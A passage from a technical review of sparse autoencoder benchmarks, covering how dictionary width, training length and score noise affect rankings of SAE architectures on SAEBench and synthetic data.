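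The comparison gives ReLU and ConSDL a small advantage. Neither sets L0 directly, so Choi and colleagues chose among settings within 15% of each target, picking the one with the highest product of similarity score and the share of latents that are neither dead nor duplicated. They therefore chose these two methods' settings partly by the score they used to compare methods. This could account for a lead of 0.01 or 0.02, but not for ConSDL's larger leads, and ReLU collapsed despite the same advantage.

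The probing results are less useful for studying width because L0 rises with it, from 32 at the smallest width to 64 at the middle one and 128 at the largest. This keeps about 1% of the dictionary active, but any change in the ranking of the methods could come from width or L0. Most of the methods also score about the same. With 12,288 latents on GPT-2 Small, six of the seven have an AUC of 0.74 or 0.75 with a single latent, and only MP-SAE is clearly behind, at 0.67.

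These results show that reversals between architectures occur at matched width and nearly matched L0, and can be much larger than the noise between seeds. They don't show how often reversals occur on SAEBench scores or what happens at 65k.

### Why baselines have the wrong width

Public SAEs come in a limited set of widths, and the set differs between releases. SAEBench offers 4k, 16k and 65k. Gemma Scope includes 32k at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, but *Shaped SAEs* found no 32k SAE at layer 20. Researchers who use public baselines must therefore train the new SAE at an available width, leave out some baselines, or accept a mismatch in width. Training new baselines avoids these compromises but costs money.

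The cost for a small language model can be estimated by counting calculations. Training a network takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and running one takes about two. An ordinary SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B has about 75 million parameters. Six of them, one for each L0 in a sweep, can share a single run of the language model, which only has to compute its first 13 layers, or about a billion parameters. The number of operations per token is then about

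$$6 \times 6 \times (75 \times 10^{6}) + 2 \times 10^{9} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{9}$$

Suppose a rented graphics processor (GPU) performs $2 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour. Training all six SAEs on 500 million tokens would take about 3.3 hours and cost about $10. Training them on 50 million tokens would cost about $1. The table gives estimates for the other SAEBench widths.

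| Six SAEs of one architecture on Gemma-2-2B | 50 million tokens | 500 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4k | $0.60 | $6 |
| 16k | $1 | $10 |
| 65k | $3 | $27 |

By this estimate, training all seven SAEBench architectures at all three widths on 500 million tokens would cost about $300, or about $900 with three seeds per configuration.

These figures are closer to minimums than to typical values, because they assume the GPU is always busy. Cao and colleagues report that their SAE training took 8 to 16 hours on H100 GPUs. The same arithmetic gives less than three minutes for one of their own SAEs, each of which has 8,192 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens. The reported time may cover more than one SAE, but small networks also tend to use a large GPU inefficiently, and loading data takes time. The estimate also leaves out failed runs, the search for good training settings and the benchmark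 tests.

Comparing SAEs on larger language models also takes more compute. Choi and colleagues trained roughly 700 SAEs for their main comparison, and say they used small models because testing so many methods, widths, L0 levels and seeds takes a lot of computation. A group with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a thorough comparison on a small model and a narrow one on a model that people use.

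Training baselines on less data would take less compute. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse at 5 million tokens, and at 25 and 50 million it was very close to the 500-million-token result. Accuracy in k-sparse probing was much the same at all four token counts.

SCR, RAVEL and unlearning scores changed less predictably, going up and down as the training data increased. SAEs trained on less data often did better on absorption, which fits the earlier finding that absorption rises with training time. A baseline trained on 50 million tokens is probably good enough for comparing reconstruction or probing, but it could look better on absorption than it would after full training. Comparing absorption is therefore unfair to a new SAE that trains for longer than its baselines.

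Short training is especially risky for claims about individual latents. After 5 million training tokens, only 2% of the latents in a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B had a close match in the fully trained SAE, rising to 29% after 50 million. Two SAEs can therefore have similar benchmark scores but largely different dictionaries.

The saving may also be smaller than one would expect from the token counts. Ghosh and colleagues kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from each new batch of text and discarded the rest, so the language model still had to process all of the text. An author who stops after 50 million tokens would save more but would train on less varied text, which might give worse results.

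The two main examples are a BatchTopK SAE with 16k latents and a ReLU SAE with 65k. Each example fairly tests the effect of training data, since its width and architecture stay fixed. Comparing the two graphs to see which architecture needs more data would confound architecture with width.

### SAEBench's advice to authors

Karvonen and colleagues advise authors to sweep L0 but not width, even though Matryoshka's advantage in their results depends on width. Authors who followed this advice could test a similar design only at a width of 16k, find little improvement and abandon it.

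A sweep over width can be less detailed than one over L0. By the estimate above, training at three levels of L0 at both 16k and 65k would cost about $23 per architecture with 500 million tokens, compared with $27 for six levels at 65k alone. Each curve against L0 would have three points instead of six, but the comparison would show whether the new design keeps its lead at another width. For most new architectures, splitting six training runs this way seems better than using them all at one width.

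Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their own SAEBench SAEs are not directly comparable with those in Gemma Scope. Matching the width doesn't solve this, because a 16k Gemma Scope SAE was trained on 4 billion tokens, eight times as many as a 16k SAEBench SAE. Since absorption increases with training time, a new 16k SAE trained the SAEBench way could beat the Gemma Scope one on absorption partly because it had less training. The SAEBench SAEs are better baselines for the new SAE if it has one of their three available widths.

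## Whether the benchmarks can detect a reversal

Testing two architectures at several widths can detect a real reversal in their ranking only if the gap at each width is larger than the noise in the score and the score reflects how good the SAE is. In a May 2026 audit, Chanin examined both conditions for six tests: SAEBench's original k-sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, Automated Interpretability, and SAE Probes, a set of 113 probing tasks added to the suite later.

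### The smallest reliable difference

Scoring the same SAE twice can give different results because the tests involve random choices, such as which examples to sample. To measure this noise, Chanin scored a 65k JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, five times with different random seeds.

If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about $s\sqrt{2}$. Chanin sets the smallest reliable difference at

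$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 1.41\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

Two equally good SAEs would differ by more than this in about 5% of comparisons. The factor is 2.78, rather than the 1.96 used when the true standard deviation is known, because five runs give only a rough estimate of it.

To apply these thresholds to a reversal, suppose architecture A leads by 0.02 at 16k and architecture B leads by 0.02 at 65k.

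| Score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference | Is a lead of 0.02 reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Probes, one latent | 0.001 | 0.004 | Yes |
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.001 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Original probing, five latents | 0.003 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Automated Interpretability | 0.004 | 0.016 | Yes |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.008 | 0.031 | No |
| Original probing, one latent | 0.009 | 0.035 | No |
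| TPP, 50 latents | 0.021 | 0.083 | No |

On the last three scores, noise alone could produce both leads. These scores would not support even the weaker claim that the lead changed with width. The lead moved by 0.04 in total. Because that change combines four noisy scores, its threshold is $\sqrt{2}$ times the threshold for a single lead: 0.044 for SCR, 0.050 for original probing and 0.117 for TPP.

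Averaging $S$ runs of the tests for each SAE lowers the threshold to $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$, which is about $2.3\,s$ for three runs and $1.5\,s$ for five. (Chanin's text gives $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, which don't follow from the formula.) With five runs, a lead of 0.02 would be reliable on SCR and original probing, but still not on TPP.

The thresholds are rules of thumb, because the noise differed by up to about a factor of two among the four SAEs Chanin tested this way. A lead of 0.02 on Automated Interpretability might not be reliable for a noisier SAE.

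### Training seeds can pick the winner

Scoring one SAE repeatedly doesn't show how much the result would change if someone trained the same design again. To test this, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. All had 32,768 latents and an L0 of 100, and the variants differed only in how many inner prefixes each training step used.

The table divides the variation in several scores into the parts due to the choice of variant, the training seed, and changes between nine points in the same training run.

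| Score | Variant | Training seed | Point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Probes, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| SCR, 20 latents | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| TPP, 20 latents | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Original probing, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Chanin treats a share above 20% for the variant as reliable evidence of a real difference. Only seven of 34 scores met that threshold: three measures of reconstruction, the fraction of live latents, SAE Probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL's disentanglement score.

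On nine of the 34 scores, each of the three seeds had a different best variant. These included SCR with 10 latents, TPP with 10 or 20, and original probing with one. Three random picks from four variants would all differ 38% of the time, so the count is weak evidence by itself. Still, if someone trained each variant only once, the seed would largely determine the winner on these scores.

SAEBench has the same risk because it uses a single training run per setting. If TopK and JumpReLU changed order on SCR between widths of 16k and 65k, a different training seed might undo the change. Larger differences are more reliable. When Chanin compared BatchTopK with Matryoshka SAEs at L0 levels of 50 and 100, the scores ranked the four SAEs fairly similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with only 0.08 among the Matryoshka variants.

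### Scores that fall during training

Chanin trained those four BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them throughout training. With 50 or more latents switched off, SCR and TPP fell in all four SAEs as training continued. With only 10 switched off, SCR also fell in the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Chanin treats these declines as a sign that the scores are faulty, since taken at face value they would mean that more training makes an SAE worse.

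Absorption could also explain why SCR falls with few latents, since absorption rises with training time and should lower any score that is sensitive to it. With 10 latents, SCR fell in neither Matryoshka SAE, as you'd expect if absorption caused the decline. But absorption doesn't explain why SCR also fell in the Matryoshka SAEs at larger limits on the number of latents.

### Scores compared with known features

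A comparison with known features doesn't depend on assumptions about training. Chanin used *SynthSAEBench*, whose artificial activations contain 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 parent-child trees. Features occur on between 0.05% and 40% of inputs, and an input contains 34 features on average.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents on this data, one for each combination of five architectures and seven L0 levels from 15 to 45. Artificial versions of the tests used known features in place of concepts such as professions. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's scores and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the decoder directions match the true features. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the test ranks the SAEs in the same order as MCC.

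| Test | Latents used | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for combinations of features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.48 / 0.68 / 0.87 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |

At a limit of 500, SCR tends to give better dictionaries lower scores. With only 10 latents switched off, a perfect dictionary built from the true features had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On three altered versions of the data, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each figure comes from only five trained SAEs. TPP correlates better with MCC at large limits, but at every limit in the table it correlates negatively with how accurately the latents detect their features.

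Chanin advises against using either score. This seems right for TPP. SCR with 10 or 20 latents may still separate very different SAEs, but it is a poor way to rank SAEs of similar quality.

SAE Probes is the most reliable of the six tests, but it uses only the encoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a 16k Gemma Scope SAE, its SAE Probes score stayed at 0.881, while its RAVEL score, which depends on the decoder, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. RAVEL's disentanglement score has equally little noise, so someone looking for a reversal could use both tests.

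### Consequences for the evidence on width

Part of the evidence that wider SAEs are worse comes from SCR and TPP, so the audit weakens it. The audit also weakens Karvonen and colleagues' check on SCR, which used limits of up to 500 latents, because SCR already correlates negatively with MCC at a limit of 50 in the synthetic test. However, the problem may begin at a higher limit in wide dictionaries, since 500 latents are 12% of a 4k dictionary and only 0.8% of a 65k one.

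Chanin also scored a 16k SAE from Gemma Scope five times, so it can be compared with the 65k one. With 20 latents switched off, the average SCR score is 0.363 at 16k and 0.263 at 65k, a gap well above the noise. But 20 latents are the same share of the wider dictionary as 5 are of the narrower one, and with 5 switched off the 16k SAE scores 0.215. So the narrower SAE scores higher when the number of latents is equal, but lower when the share is equal. The two SAEs were also trained on different amounts of data, so width may not be the only cause of either gap.

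Chanin left absorption out of the audit because it diagnoses one particular failure instead of measuring overall quality, so the noise in absorption scores is unknown. Matryoshka's lead of 0.44 over BatchTopK at 65k would fall within the noise of two single scores only if the standard deviation were at least 0.11. The highest Chanin found for any audited score, on any of the four SAEs, was 0.06. A reversal at 4k would be harder to confirm, because Matryoshka and BatchTopK could both have very little absorption there.

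All 35 synthetic SAEs in the audit have 4,096 latents, so the correlations show only whether a score ranks SAEs correctly at that width. A score could do so and still favour wide or narrow dictionaries when widths differ.

### What a synthetic benchmark could settle

Synthetic data could answer the width question more directly than any of these scores. Because the true features are known, a researcher could train each architecture at several widths and check which features it recovers. Training also takes little compute. An SAE with 4,096 latents takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU, so five architectures with five seeds each would take about eight hours at one L0. Wider dictionaries would take longer, and a fair test would need several L0 levels because the best L0 depends on width.

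In the published results of *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs have the best MCC and detect features most accurately, despite poor reconstruction. Their F1 peaks at about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained directly on the activations. For most architectures, the five training seeds give almost identical results, so small differences are much easier to detect than on SAEBench.

The appendices vary several properties of the data, including the strength of feature correlations and the depth of the trees, but every SAE has 4,096 latents, so the original ranking applies to only one width.

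Matryoshka may also have benefited from the choice of prefixes, which end at 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. The first three numbers match the feature counts of the top three levels of the trees. But Matryoshka also did best with deeper, narrower trees, so the match probably isn't the whole explanation.

The MCC needs care when the width changes. For an SAE with $L$ latents and data with $N$ true features, it is

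$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{matching}} \left| w_j \cdot d_i \right|$$

Here $w_j$ is a decoder direction and $d_i$ a true feature direction, both of length 1. The matching pairs latents with features one to one to maximize their total similarity.

The denominator is the smaller of $L$, the number of latents, and $N$, the number of features. Features without a latent therefore don't lower the score when the dictionary is too small, and surplus latents don't lower it when the dictionary is too large. In the invented examples below, every latent either matches a feature exactly or has no similarity to its partner.

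| Latents ($L$) | Features recovered, out of 16,384 | Denominator | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3,072 | 4,096 | 0.75 |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.50 |
| 65,536 | 12,288 | 16,384 | 0.75 |

The 16k dictionary recovers far more features than the 4k one but has a lower MCC. The 65k dictionary has the same MCC as the 4k one, although it recovers four times as many features and has 53,248 latents that match nothing. MCC is therefore misleading for comparing different widths, but it can still reveal a reversal because two architectures of equal width have the same denominator.

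### Tests at a second width

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests SAEs with 4,096 and 16,384 latents on a slightly altered version of this data. It proposes BeFOND, which has no encoder and finds the active latents in repeated steps, so that latents with overlapping directions can suppress one another. BeFOND ranks first on MCC at both widths. The 16,384-latent comparison is less controlled for the older architectures, because their target L0 ranges from 20 for Matryoshka to 45 for JumpReLU.

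Vafaii and colleagues' experiments with 4,096 latents also show that synthetic data can reveal a reversal. They kept the number of latents and features fixed and varied the dimension of the activations. The table gives the MCC for two of the older architectures, averaged over three seeds.

| Dimensions | Matryoshka | JumpReLU | Higher MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 0.671 | 0.739 | JumpReLU |
| 1,024 | 0.749 | 0.740 | Matryoshka |
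| 768 | 0.756 | 0.745 | Matryoshka |
| 512 | 0.697 | 0.741 | JumpReLU |
| 384 | 0.623 | 0.712 | JumpReLU |
| 256 | 0.509 | 0.559 | JumpReLU |

Within each row, the same architecture wins with all three seeds, even where its lead is only about 0.01. Matryoshka's first place among the older architectures at 768 dimensions, the standard setting, therefore doesn't hold for most of the other dimensions.

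*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a different winner on other synthetic data, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and one latent for each feature. In one setting, TopK recovered nearly all the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none. In another, where some features were more common than others, every architecture found only the most common ones, and TopK again did best. The contrast shows that rankings on synthetic data depend heavily on how researchers build the data, but it is weak evidence about width, because the SynthSAEBench paper didn't test TopK and the data differ in many ways.

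Vafaii and colleagues also compared architectures on Gemma-2-2B, at widths from 16k to 524k and with several training seeds. BeFOND's lead over Matryoshka in single-latent accuracy on the 113 probing tasks grows from roughly 0.003 at 16k to 0.015 at 524k. Chanin's threshold for comparing two single scores is 0.004, so the lead would be too small to trust at 16k but clear at 524k.

Short training may have widened BeFOND's lead. Vafaii and colleagues trained their SAEs on only 50 million tokens, while Koriagin and colleagues' estimate of about 1,200 unique activations per latent implies roughly 630 million for a 524k dictionary. However, BeFOND has a similar lead over a 524k JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope that was trained on 8 billion tokens, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

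On RAVEL, BatchTopK beats Matryoshka at 524k in these experiments, whereas Matryoshka leads at 65k in SAEBench. Width could have caused this reversal, but the SAEs in these experiments were also trained on a tenth as much data. On the probing tasks with five latents, the ranking by AUC and F1 changes between widths within the same experiments, though the methods differ less than they do with one latent.
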